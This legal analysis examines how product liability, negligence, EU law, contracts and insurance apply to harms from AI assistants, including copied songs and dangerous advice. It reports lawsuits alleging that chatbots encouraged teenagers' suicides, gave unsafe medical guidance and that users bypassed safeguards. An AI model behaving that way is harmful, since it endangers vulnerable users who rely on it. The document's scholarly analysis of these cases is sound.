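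In 1944 the California Supreme Court decided the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Most of the judges let her win by inferring that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that negligence should not matter. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. An injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over its prices. Traynor added that buyers no longer had the means or skill to check whether a product was sound. The court adopted his approach in 1963. *The platform is the product*, published on SCOCAblog, a blog about the court, argues that California should now extend this approach to the features of social media platforms.

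Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a chapter for law students, explains that these doctrines matter most when an injured person would recover nothing under ordinary rules, for example because she cannot prove her case against the company.

Traynor's reasons apply to an assistant's hidden sources about as well as to a flaw in glass. The developer cannot fully explain a particular output, but it is clearly better placed than the buyer, which is all Traynor's argument requires of a maker. However, the argument also assumes that a product caused the damage.

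### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

The readers who sued the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* lost. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Sneed (1991) distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He thought liability without fault for words could seriously inhibit people who want to share ideas. The readers proposed limiting this liability to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities, but Sneed thought nobody could draw such a line because ideas are so often linked to action.

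The readers had a stronger argument when they compared the guide to flight charts, which several courts had held to be products. One was a California appeals court, in a case about a chart that failed to show the highest land near a landing site. A chart and a mushroom guide both describe nature to people who may die if the description is wrong. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, and that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another. He thought the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass.

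This distinction is hard to apply to an assistant because its output can resemble either a chart or a guide. The two may differ in how mechanically people rely on them. A pilot in cloud follows the numbers on a chart, while a mushroom picker still has to compare each mushroom with the guide's description. A user who photographs a mushroom and asks an assistant whether it is edible relies on the answer much as the pilot relies on the chart. If she asks for an essay on the history of mushroom picking, the output is much closer to a book.

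The court also refused to hold Putnam liable for negligence, because publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their books. A duty to warn readers about errors would have required the same checking. A provider has a weaker claim to this protection. Putnam published what two British authors had written, and readers could identify those authors. A provider's own system generates the answer, and when the answer repeats a memorized passage, the user does not know who wrote it.

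### How courts have treated chatbots since Garcia

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began talking to the role-playing characters on Character.AI in April 2023. He became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims.

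On May 21, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. The judge treated Character Technologies' app as a product "so far as" the claims came from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case about a person struck by a Lyft driver. That court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff claimed its design had distracted the driver.

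At that stage, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She also found that the companies plausibly owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control.

Google had not distributed the app, but the case also raised the question of whether a developer can be liable as the maker of a component when someone builds its model into a larger product, as AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses. The judge allowed that claim because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. The same theory might apply to the developer of a model inside a deployer's advertising app.

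The ruling's distinction between design and content is less firm than it looks. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a lawyer could say that about almost any harmful answer. A court could preserve the distinction by asking whether the proposed alternative design works regardless of what the chatbot writes. An age check does, but a filter that catches bad advice about mushrooms has to judge the advice, which is close to the task that the court in *Winter* refused to impose on publishers. A filter for copied songs falls in between, because it has to examine the content but not judge whether it is true or harmful.

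The well-known ruling also did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because the judge had to assume they were. The defendants did not get permission for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury considered the design claims. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome of this litigation.

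A claim is also worth only what the defendant can pay. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. For anyone who still has a claim, the theory about component makers could matter more than whether the app itself was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims may survive even if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. The parents also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted material outright but only take extra care with requests about suicide.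 Proof of this would be good evidence that a stricter design was feasible.

*Raine* is now part of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In February, a judge ordered the courts to handle these cases, initially twelve, together. Lawyers filed four more suits on October 14, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the organization behind them expects them to join. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Precedent favors the company because courts have typically seen software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. But according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts are moving toward an analysis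 based on how software functions.

In a related federal case, Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI over his death. He killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on April 13 a judge refused to pause the suit while the state cases continue. The judge was deciding which court should go first and did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

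Plaintiffs may not need to show that an assistant's output is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog, the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, so the plaintiffs won on negligence alone. The award was $6 million, half of it punitive, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. State governments have found another way to avoid the question. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, an accusation a state can prove without showing that ChatGPT is legally a product.

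After *Winter*, plaintiffs can still sue over false statements under defamation law, and they are doing so against AI companies. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI.

### The new European rules

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that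 nobody supplies commercially.

A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to the American consumer expectations test than to a test based on alternative designs. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

The Directive raises a problem similar to the one in *Winter*. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice had taken a similar view of printed advice in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat joint pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper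 a defective product.

A provider will argue that a wrong answer from its assistant is also just information. The injured user can reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, whereas the assistant's software is made to produce answers, and it fails at that function when the answers are dangerous. I expect this argument to persuade a court most easily when a company sells the assistant for a particular risky task, such as calculating doses.

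The Directive covers only certain losses of individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to mental health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims because the rules now cover a wider range of products and losses. The rules also no longer set a minimum amount for property damage.

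They also help claimants with proof. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

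Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If a deployer builds an advertising app on another company's model, the deployer is the manufacturer of the app and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative can also be liable, so a European user does not have to sue abroad.

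Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, and many have been slow. A first state had done so by around the start of 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. The German government adopted a draft law on December 17, 2025, according to *PLD implementation tracker*. In France, a parliamentary question about when a bill would arrive had gone unanswered. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* still found little progress in many countries. An injured person generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so where a state misses the deadline, courts can only interpret existing national law as closely in line with the Directive as that law's wording allows.

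The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Why product law does not cover a copied song

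The café owner loses money, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. She has to pay the song's owner and perhaps a lawyer, and she wasted what she spent on the advertisement.

American product law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. The rule that most states adopted covers physical harm to people or their property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a product claim under maritime law over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, leaving the buyers with whatever remedies their contracts provided. State courts apply similar rules. Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers of financial information liable. Sneed's opinion in *Winter* cites rulings for Standard & Poor's and the *Wall Street Journal* against investors who had relied on inaccurate reports. The European Directive also limits compensation to the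 losses it lists, and its preamble specifically excludes purely financial loss.

The rule has two usual justifications. First, an accident physically injures only the people near it, while a single error can cost an unlimited number of people money. Second, businesses can decide by contract who bears a financial risk and set the price accordingly. The first reason is somewhat persuasive for an assistant with millions of users. The second is less persuasive when the user is a café owner who clicked to accept standard terms and had no chance to negotiate them.

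She would therefore usually need a claim in contract, which depends on what the provider promised, or in negligence. Negligence is difficult because many courts apply the rule against purely financial loss there too. German law, for example, mainly protects life, health, liberty and property against carelessness, not a person's wealth in general. American courts make an exception for businesses that carelessly give false information to guide others in their business. A tune contains no information, so she would have to point to a statement, such as the assistant's assurance that the melody was original. The provider would then rely on its general warning about errors, as OpenAI successfully did in *Walters*.

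The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped her in countries that compensate financial loss, because it would have made fault easier to prove for any kind of damage that national law recognizes.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an American case, an insurer accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of law through ChatGPT. The Stanford article predicts that the insurer will borrow the argument about defective design from the social media cases. Even if a court accepts that argument, the cost of litigation is still not a physical injury, so the insurer will probably need a legal theory that does not depend on product liability.

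### A copied error that makes someone ill

Now suppose the café owner asks the assistant how to prepare garlic in oil for the tables. The assistant reproduces a passage its model memorized from an old cookbook, which wrongly advises keeping the jar at room temperature. Garlic in oil stored that way can cause botulism, and she and a customer fall ill.

Someone reading the book itself would have seen its age and might have looked for newer advice. The assistant removed that clue, so the copying is part of what made the error dangerous, although a mistake the model made up could cause the same injury.

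In the United States, the injured customer and café owner would have to overcome *Winter*. Their best argument would be that the system was defectively designed because it presented an old passage as a current answer, with no source and no check against food safety guidance. A court that follows *Garcia* might let this claim go to trial. It might instead decide that the claim is about the advice itself, in which case the customer and owner would have to prove negligence and persuade the court that a provider owes more care than a publisher.

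In the EU, the café owner and the customer both have damage that the Directive covers, and the customer can claim without having used the assistant. The café owner could not claim for the spoiled oil because she used it only in her business. Disclosure would be valuable because the provider may have kept the instruction and the answer. They would not need to prove that the passage came from the cookery book, which would be harder. It is enough that the assistant was unsafe and that its answer led to the illness.

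People have already sued over bad medical answers, though not over copied ones. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

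### Warnings, misuse and professional users

Two examples show how a provider's defenses would work: a dietitian who uses an assistant to write a client's meal plan, and a consumer who asks the assistant for one directly.

A warning protects the provider better against a claim by the dietitian than against one by the consumer. A professional who reads that the assistant makes mistakes about drug interactions knows what to check, and the dietitian probably knew about the risk already. Under Florida law, the court in *Garcia* explained, a person cannot blame an injury on a failure to warn if they knew of the danger or never read the warning provided. The consumer may have read the notice and still be unable to tell which line of the plan is wrong.

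Even a clear warning is not a defense to a claim of defective design. American courts generally expect a manufacturer to remove a danger when it reasonably can, not just warn people about it. Under the European preamble, too, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

The defense of misuse depends on what the maker could foresee. In its response to the Raines, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards. But the provider of a popular chatbot can foresee that teenagers will use it regardless of its terms, and a foreseeable misuse usually does not defeat the claim. The provider's argument is stronger against a dietitian who knowingly uses a general chatbot to calculate tube feeding after the provider has specifically told professionals not to. In both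 legal systems, the injured person's own fault may still reduce the compensation.

Drug makers have a further defense under the learned intermediary doctrine, which says that a company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides what to prescribe. A provider could make the same argument against the dietitian's client. It would need to show that the dietitian received a specific warning and used professional judgment, which is doubtful if the dietitian merely forwarded the plan. The doctrine concerns warnings, so the client could still argue that the design was defective.

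The consumer has no intermediary. American courts have refused to apply the learned intermediary doctrine to some mass vaccination programs for the same reason, since no doctor made a decision about the individual patient. The parents in the epilepsy case go further and allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license. If they are right, the assistant took the doctor's role, and OpenAI cannot claim that it relied on a doctor to pass on its warnings.

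## Who can prevent the loss most cheaply, and who has agreed to pay

One reason for keeping purely financial losses out of product law is that businesses can divide such risks by contract. Providers of AI assistants have done so in terms that many users never read. One standard for judging those terms, from the economics of law, is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

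### The cheapest avoider and the Hand formula

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, developed this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to keep down the total of the harm accidents do and the money people spend preventing them. This means accepting some accidents that would cost more to prevent than the harm they do. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to take all the precautions that are worth their cost and no others.

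Judge Learned Hand had already put a similar comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man employed to look after it was away. Hand reasoned that a person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. He decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner therefore recovered less from the companies that had set the barge adrift.

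Under Hand's formula, a court compares the cost of precautions with the expected loss after the accident, and a party that took every worthwhile precaution pays nothing. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that courts instead ask which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it, then make that party pay regardless of fault. Their test suits AI assistants better because a provider can measure how often its model copies, while a court would have to estimate it.

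### A ten-cent risk

Suppose, using invented figures, each copied tune costs $10,000 in license fees, lawyers and scrapped advertising, and one output in 100,000 contains a copy. The expected loss is then 10 cents per output.

| Request | Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original tune | The user pays for a search for similar songs | $50 | At most 10 cents |
| An original tune | The provider runs a filter that catches half the copies | 0.1 cent | 5 cents |
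| A known character, with a 1 in 10 chance of a copy | The user asks for something else | Nothing | $1,000 |

Across 100 million outputs, the filter costs $100,000 and prevents $5 million in losses. If every user bought a search instead, they would spend $5 billion in total to prevent at most $10 million in losses.

Nobody knows the real copying rate, but these conclusions hold over a wide range of rates. Even a search that found every copy would be worth $50 only if more than one output in 200 contained a copy. The filter covers its cost if it catches just 1% of the copies.

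The size of the loss is harder to settle. The loss in the formula is the harm that a copy does, and a court may award much more or less than that. Part of the $10,000 is also a fee that the café owner should have paid the songwriter anyway, so that part only moves money from one person to another. If awards far exceed the real harm, providers will take precautions that cost more than they are worth.

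The filter still misses half the copies, which leaves an expected loss of 5 cents per output that nobody can cheaply prevent. Under Hand's formula, the provider has done enough, so this loss stays with the café owner or the songwriter. Under strict liability, the provider pays it and can raise its price by about 5 cents. A café can absorb 5 cents much more easily than an unlikely $10,000 bill. The provider also still has a reason to look for a better filter.

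### Whether the argument's premises hold

The argument assumes that courts can identify the cheapest avoider, that this party will respond to liability, and that it can pay.

A single cheapest avoider is hard to identify because several parties can each take a cheap precaution. The developer can remove duplicated songs before training, the provider can filter outputs, the deployer can leave the filter on, and the user can avoid asking for a famous character. The song's owner can also help by supplying the song for comparison, since a filter cannot recognize it otherwise. Courts would therefore have to ask who could have prevented the particular copy.

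In the original example, the provider can clearly prevent the loss most cheaply. In variant A, the answer depends on how much the singer's name raised the risk, which the provider could measure by running the instruction many times with and without the name. In variant B, the provider can easily compare the output with the fetched page, and the user can easily open any link that the assistant shows.

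Providers are also more likely to respond to liability. A company that generates 100 million outputs has a strong reason to save 5 cents on each, while someone who makes one advertisement a year will not change her habits over a 10-cent risk, even if she knows about it.

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the legal rule would matter less if bargaining were free, because the parties could pay whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* summarizes a 2024 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which a developer that trains a small AI model on an identifiable collection can negotiate with the owners first, but one that trains on web-scale data cannot. According to the paper, this supports allowing web-scale training and letting owners who suffer harm claim compensation afterwards.

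Some AI developers can pay far more than others. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One*, reports that a court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in July. The settlement covered how the company had acquired and copied books, and it left claims about outputs open. At the invented price of $10,000 per copy, $1.5 billion would pay for 150,000 copied tunes. Character.AI, by contrast, is already in bankruptcy. Liability has the weakest effect on the developers with the least money, because a company that could never pay for a large loss has less reason to prevent one.

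### Objections to making developers pay for every copy

If developers paid for every copy, a user who wanted a famous character would have no financial reason to stop asking for it. In the example, each such request has an expected loss of $1,000, and a filter that caught half the copies would still leave $500. This is a good argument for giving the provider a defense when the user's own instruction caused the copying. Cohen's payment rule has no such defense. The argument doesn't justify charging the café owner, who gave no such instruction.

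A second objection is that liability would burden small developers. Expected damages grow with use, so a service with a million outputs would expect 10 copies and $100,000 in losses. The cost of prevention may not fall in proportion for smaller services. A catalogue of songs for the filter that cost $500,000 a year would be well worth buying for a provider with 100 million outputs but not for one with a million, which would save only $50,000. Small companies could share a filtering service. Where no such service exists, a court that applied Hand's formula could reasonably expect less of them. Goodyear's proposal, under which developers act only on reported copies, would also be cheaper for newcomers.

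Open-weight developers have a more serious complaint, since they cannot see what people ask for, filter the answers or change copies of the model that others have downloaded. They can still remove duplicates from the training data and test for memorization before release. After release, a company that runs the model as a service is better placed to prevent copying. If the café owner runs the model on her own computer, nobody filters its outputs unless she does. It seems fair to make her pay for the lack of a filter only if she had some way of knowing that she was giving one up.

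The third objection is that frightened providers will block lawful music. As a rough test, suppose that each lawful tune the filter blocks in the example costs a user $1 in time and annoyance. If the filter blocks 1% of lawful tunes, that adds 1 cent to the cost of each output, and the filter is still worth having. At 5%, the added cost is 5 cents, which cancels the benefit. A provider might block even more, because it pays for the copies it lets through while its users bear most of the cost of the tunes it blocks. Competition limits this to some extent, since annoyed customers can leave. A court could also limit it by reducing damages for a provider whose filter met a reasonable standard, but this would leave some songwriters unpaid.

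### Rules that divide the loss

Under American copyright law, a defendant who has paid has no right to contribution from the others, but some other legal systems let defendants divide the loss among themselves. Under Britain's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court sets each party's share according to its responsibility for the damage. Under the German Civil Code, the shares are equal unless something else determines the split. Either rule could help the café owner, but only if the provider is also liable.

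Equal shares preserve some of the incentive to prevent copying. If the provider pays half of every loss, the filter costs it a tenth of a cent per output and saves it 2.5 cents, so it still buys the filter. A user who asks for the famous character faces an expected bill of $500 and still has reason to ask for something else. The incentive fails for more expensive precautions. A better filter that cost another 3 cents and caught all the remaining copies would prevent 5 cents of loss, but it would save the provider only 2.5 cents, so the provider would not buy it. Equal shares would also charge the café owner $5,000 for a copy that she could not have prevented at any sensible cost.

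Dividing liability according to what the user intended would spare a user who cannot tell that the assistant has copied. IPWatchdog's June 2024 article *Intent-Centered Fault Apportionment in AI Copyright Infringement* contrasts a user who types "Snoopy" with one who types "a white dog on a red house". The first plainly wants the cartoon character. The second may want any white dog, or may want Snoopy and hope to get past a filter. The article warns that a company could apply its own subjective standard of intent to avoid paying.

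A court could avoid some of this guesswork by asking how much the user's wording raised the risk and whether the user could have known that. If naming Snoopy raises the chance of a copy from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, nearly all of the expected loss comes from the name, and the user should bear it. If an innocent-sounding description produces Snoopy just as often, the risk comes from the model. The provider would have to measure these rates and disclose them, preferably for the version of the model the user had, since an update could change them.

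### What providers promise their business customers

Contracts already divide much of the risk. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had promised to protect some customers against infringement claims over outputs. These promises generally did not cover free versions.

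Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit the company to defend business customers against claims that their paid use of its services, or the resulting outputs, violated someone's intellectual property. Anthropic also pays the judgment or any settlement it has approved. The customer has to report the claim promptly and let Anthropic run the defense. The terms cap Anthropic's other liabilities at 12 months of fees, but the cap doesn't apply to this one.

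OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make a similar promise to customers of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, and to "Enterprise" customers. "Enterprise" covers ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not ChatGPT Business, the plan aimed at smaller companies. The promise excludes features still in testing and a tool that creates synthetic voices. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI exempted this indemnity from any cap and agreed not to weaken it materially without the customer's written consent.

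Google covers paying customers of listed services. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed Gemini and the image and video generators Imagen and Veo as covered on its developer platform, but not the music generator Lyria. Google has since replaced that list. One exclusion, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, applies when a customer keeps using an output after the rights holder has complained.

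Microsoft calls its version the Customer Copyright Commitment. It covers customers with volume licensing agreements who use certain products, if they did not interfere with the safety systems, had the right to use their inputs, and neither knew nor should have known that their use was likely to infringe.

A deployer has more to do. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a company that builds an app on Microsoft's OpenAI service to instruct the model not to infringe, test the app for copied material, and keep a report of the results. For open-ended writing or coding, the company must also switch on particular filters. Customers who let text reach the user while the filter is still checking it lose protection for any text the filter later flags. A customer who makes a claim must prove that it met all the requirements. According to *Microsoft Product Terms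 Update* (2026), by the licensing adviser SAMexpert, one rule has since August covered every protected product with adjustable safety settings, even if the customer never adjusts them. Microsoft keeps the list of safeguards on a separate page and can change it without changing the contract, though it generally gives customers six months to adapt. SAMexpert reported in June that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, generally lose protection for that model's output.

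Much of this follows the economic argument. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic withdraw protection from a customer who should have known that an output infringed. Microsoft and OpenAI also withdraw it from one who turned off the filters. All four companies exclude trademark claims over commercial use. That is also sensible in most cases, because a user can usually see a logo in a picture, even if she could never recognize a copied melody.

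OpenAI's exclusion for edited outputs is harder to defend. It applies when the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Taken literally, this means a business that used another company's software to add a voice-over to a generated tune would lose its protection, even though the voice-over had nothing to do with the copying. Anthropic excludes such cases only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination, so the same business would probably keep its protection. Almost every advertiser edits the output it gets, so this difference in wording could matter more to advertisers than the lack of a cap.

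Providers also treat retrieval differently. OpenAI excludes outputs that infringe because of content from a "Third Party Offering", which may or may not include an ordinary web page as in variant B. Google's list of protected services includes a feature that bases answers on Google's search results.

### What other users agree to

The café owner probably has none of these contracts. If she pays $20 a month for an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make her responsible for the output and do not promise to defend her. They also limit OpenAI's liability to her to the fees she paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Her limit would be $240, compared with the $10,000 in the example.

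The same terms require a business to indemnify OpenAI, as far as the law permits, against other people's claims arising from its use of the service and the output. If the song's owner sued OpenAI over the tune, the café owner could owe OpenAI its legal costs. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), this obligation falls on every user, not just businesses, and the cap is the greater of six months' fees and $100. A provider would gain little from pursuing a café for a large legal bill, but it could cite the clause to refuse if the café owner asked it to share her loss.

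These terms are normal for the industry. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six services, including Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, offered to European consumers in November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality, even to paying consumers, and made users solely responsible for outputs without giving them information about the model or control over it. Pandit and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, which found that 13 providers assigned the risk of copyright infringement to the user unconditionally.

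Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, and a court that agreed could refuse to enforce them. That would protect someone who made a birthday song for a friend. The café owner bought her subscription for her business, so consumer law would mostly not apply to her, even though she had no more power to negotiate the terms than a consumer does.

### The seller's warranty against infringement

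American law has long had a sensible default rule for dividing this risk, but it applies to goods. Under section 2-312(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a merchant who regularly sells goods of a certain kind promises, even if nobody mentions it, that they are free of rightful infringement claims. If the infringement came from following the buyer's specifications, the buyer has to protect the seller from those claims instead.

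This is very close to what the economic argument supports. A shop that sells printed fabric knows its suppliers, while someone buying a tablecloth does not. But a customer who brings in a drawing of a cartoon character and orders 500 tablecloths has chosen the design. A user who asked for Elsa and Anna would resemble that customer, whereas a request for an original tune is hardly a specification.

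But goods are movable things, and a subscription to an assistant that runs on the provider's computers looks like a service. When a deal combines the two, American courts have usually asked which part predominates. They have often treated software on a disk as goods, but are less likely to treat access to hosted software that way. The café owner could argue that she bought a tune and the computing was only a means of making it. Even if a court accepted that, the warranty applies "unless otherwise agreed", and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms expressly disclaim any warranty of non-infringement.

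European consumers have more protection. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content covers services as well as downloads, and gives consumers a remedy if someone else's intellectual property rights prevent or limit their use of what they were supplied. A company cannot exclude this remedy by contract. It is normally a correction, a price reduction or a cancellation, and national law decides whether the consumer can also recover damages. Again, a café owner who buys for her business is not a consumer, so the directive does not protect her.

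### Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

The café owner may have had some insurance protection without realizing it. The standard liability policy for American businesses covers certain injuries from advertising, including copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertisement. It excludes infringement the policyholder knew about, and it usually excludes companies whose business is advertising, but a café that unknowingly published a copied tune is close to the case the policy was written for.

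Insurers can now remove that protection. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and another removes cover only for advertising injury. Either would leave her uninsured for the tune. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for some of its policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

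Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI copying, not only because the technology is new but also because claims can come in clusters. A kitchen fire in one café has little bearing on the risk in another, so an insurer can average such losses across thousands of policies. But a model may return the same memorized song to many customers in the same month. The provider can then block the song, while the insurer can only keep paying claims or withdraw.

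### Whom the terms leave uncovered

The providers' exclusions mostly depend on who could have prevented the copying, but their choice of which customers to cover does not. Suppose a large advertising agency and a café receive the same tune from the same model. The same filter would have stopped both copies, and the agency also has lawyers and music experts who might have recognized the song. Yet the provider covers only the agency, and the café owner promises to protect the provider.

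The difference in protection has a commercial explanation, since business customers pay more and protection is part of what they buy. But a provider willing to bear this risk without a cap for its largest customers presumably expects it to be small. If the remaining loss really were about 5 cents per output, covering everyone would add little to the price of a subscription. Providers may also fear careless users they can't vet, though the existing exclusions for people who should have known about the copying would already rule out many of them.

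Several other groups have no cover from the provider. If the café owner had used an advertising app, the provider's promise would cover the app's maker, and she would depend on whatever that company had promised her. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no service provider to make such a promise.

The promises also cover only intellectual property, and for physical harm the customer can be the one who must indemnify the provider. Microsoft requires customers to indemnify it for claims from any use in which a failure could cause death or serious injury, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. Between the two companies, the customer therefore bears the cost of a defective design that it had no part in.

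The song's owner is not a party to any of these contracts, so they cannot bind the owner. An indemnity for the café owner would still help the song's owner, because a company with money would then cover damages that the café owner might be unable to pay.

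## When an agent acts without the user reviewing its work

Providers' terms make users responsible for outputs, which assumes that users see an output before using it. In variant C, the café owner tells an agent to advertise her new breakfast menu, and it writes a script, composes a tune, edits a video and posts it on her account. She sees none of this work before it is posted, so the owner of the copied song may hear the advertisement before she does.

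### What the missing review changes

In the original example, publishing was clearly the café owner's act, because she chose the recording and posted it. In variant C, the agent did both. She caused an advertisement to appear by giving the agent access to her account and asking for one, but she did not select the recording. A court that follows *Cablevision* would probably still treat the publication as hers, because she gave a command and a machine carried it out. A court that asks who selected the work has more reason than in the original example to consider whether the provider is responsible.

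She has also lost the chance to check the agent's work, but listening to the tune would probably not have warned her, because she had never heard the song. In the invented figures from the discussion of costs, copying causes an expected loss of 10 cents per tune. If she would recognize one copied song in 20, listening prevents half a cent of that loss. Listening is still worth her time, because she would notice at once if the agent had got the prices wrong or accused a rival café of failing a hygiene inspection. A court that blames her for skipping the review should therefore ask what the review would have revealed.

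Agents can also produce far more than a person could review. If one output in 100,000 contains a copy, a chain of cafés whose agents produce 100,000 outputs a year has a 63% chance of producing at least one copy that year. The chain's risk begins to resemble a provider's, and it has much more reason than a single café to pay for prevention.

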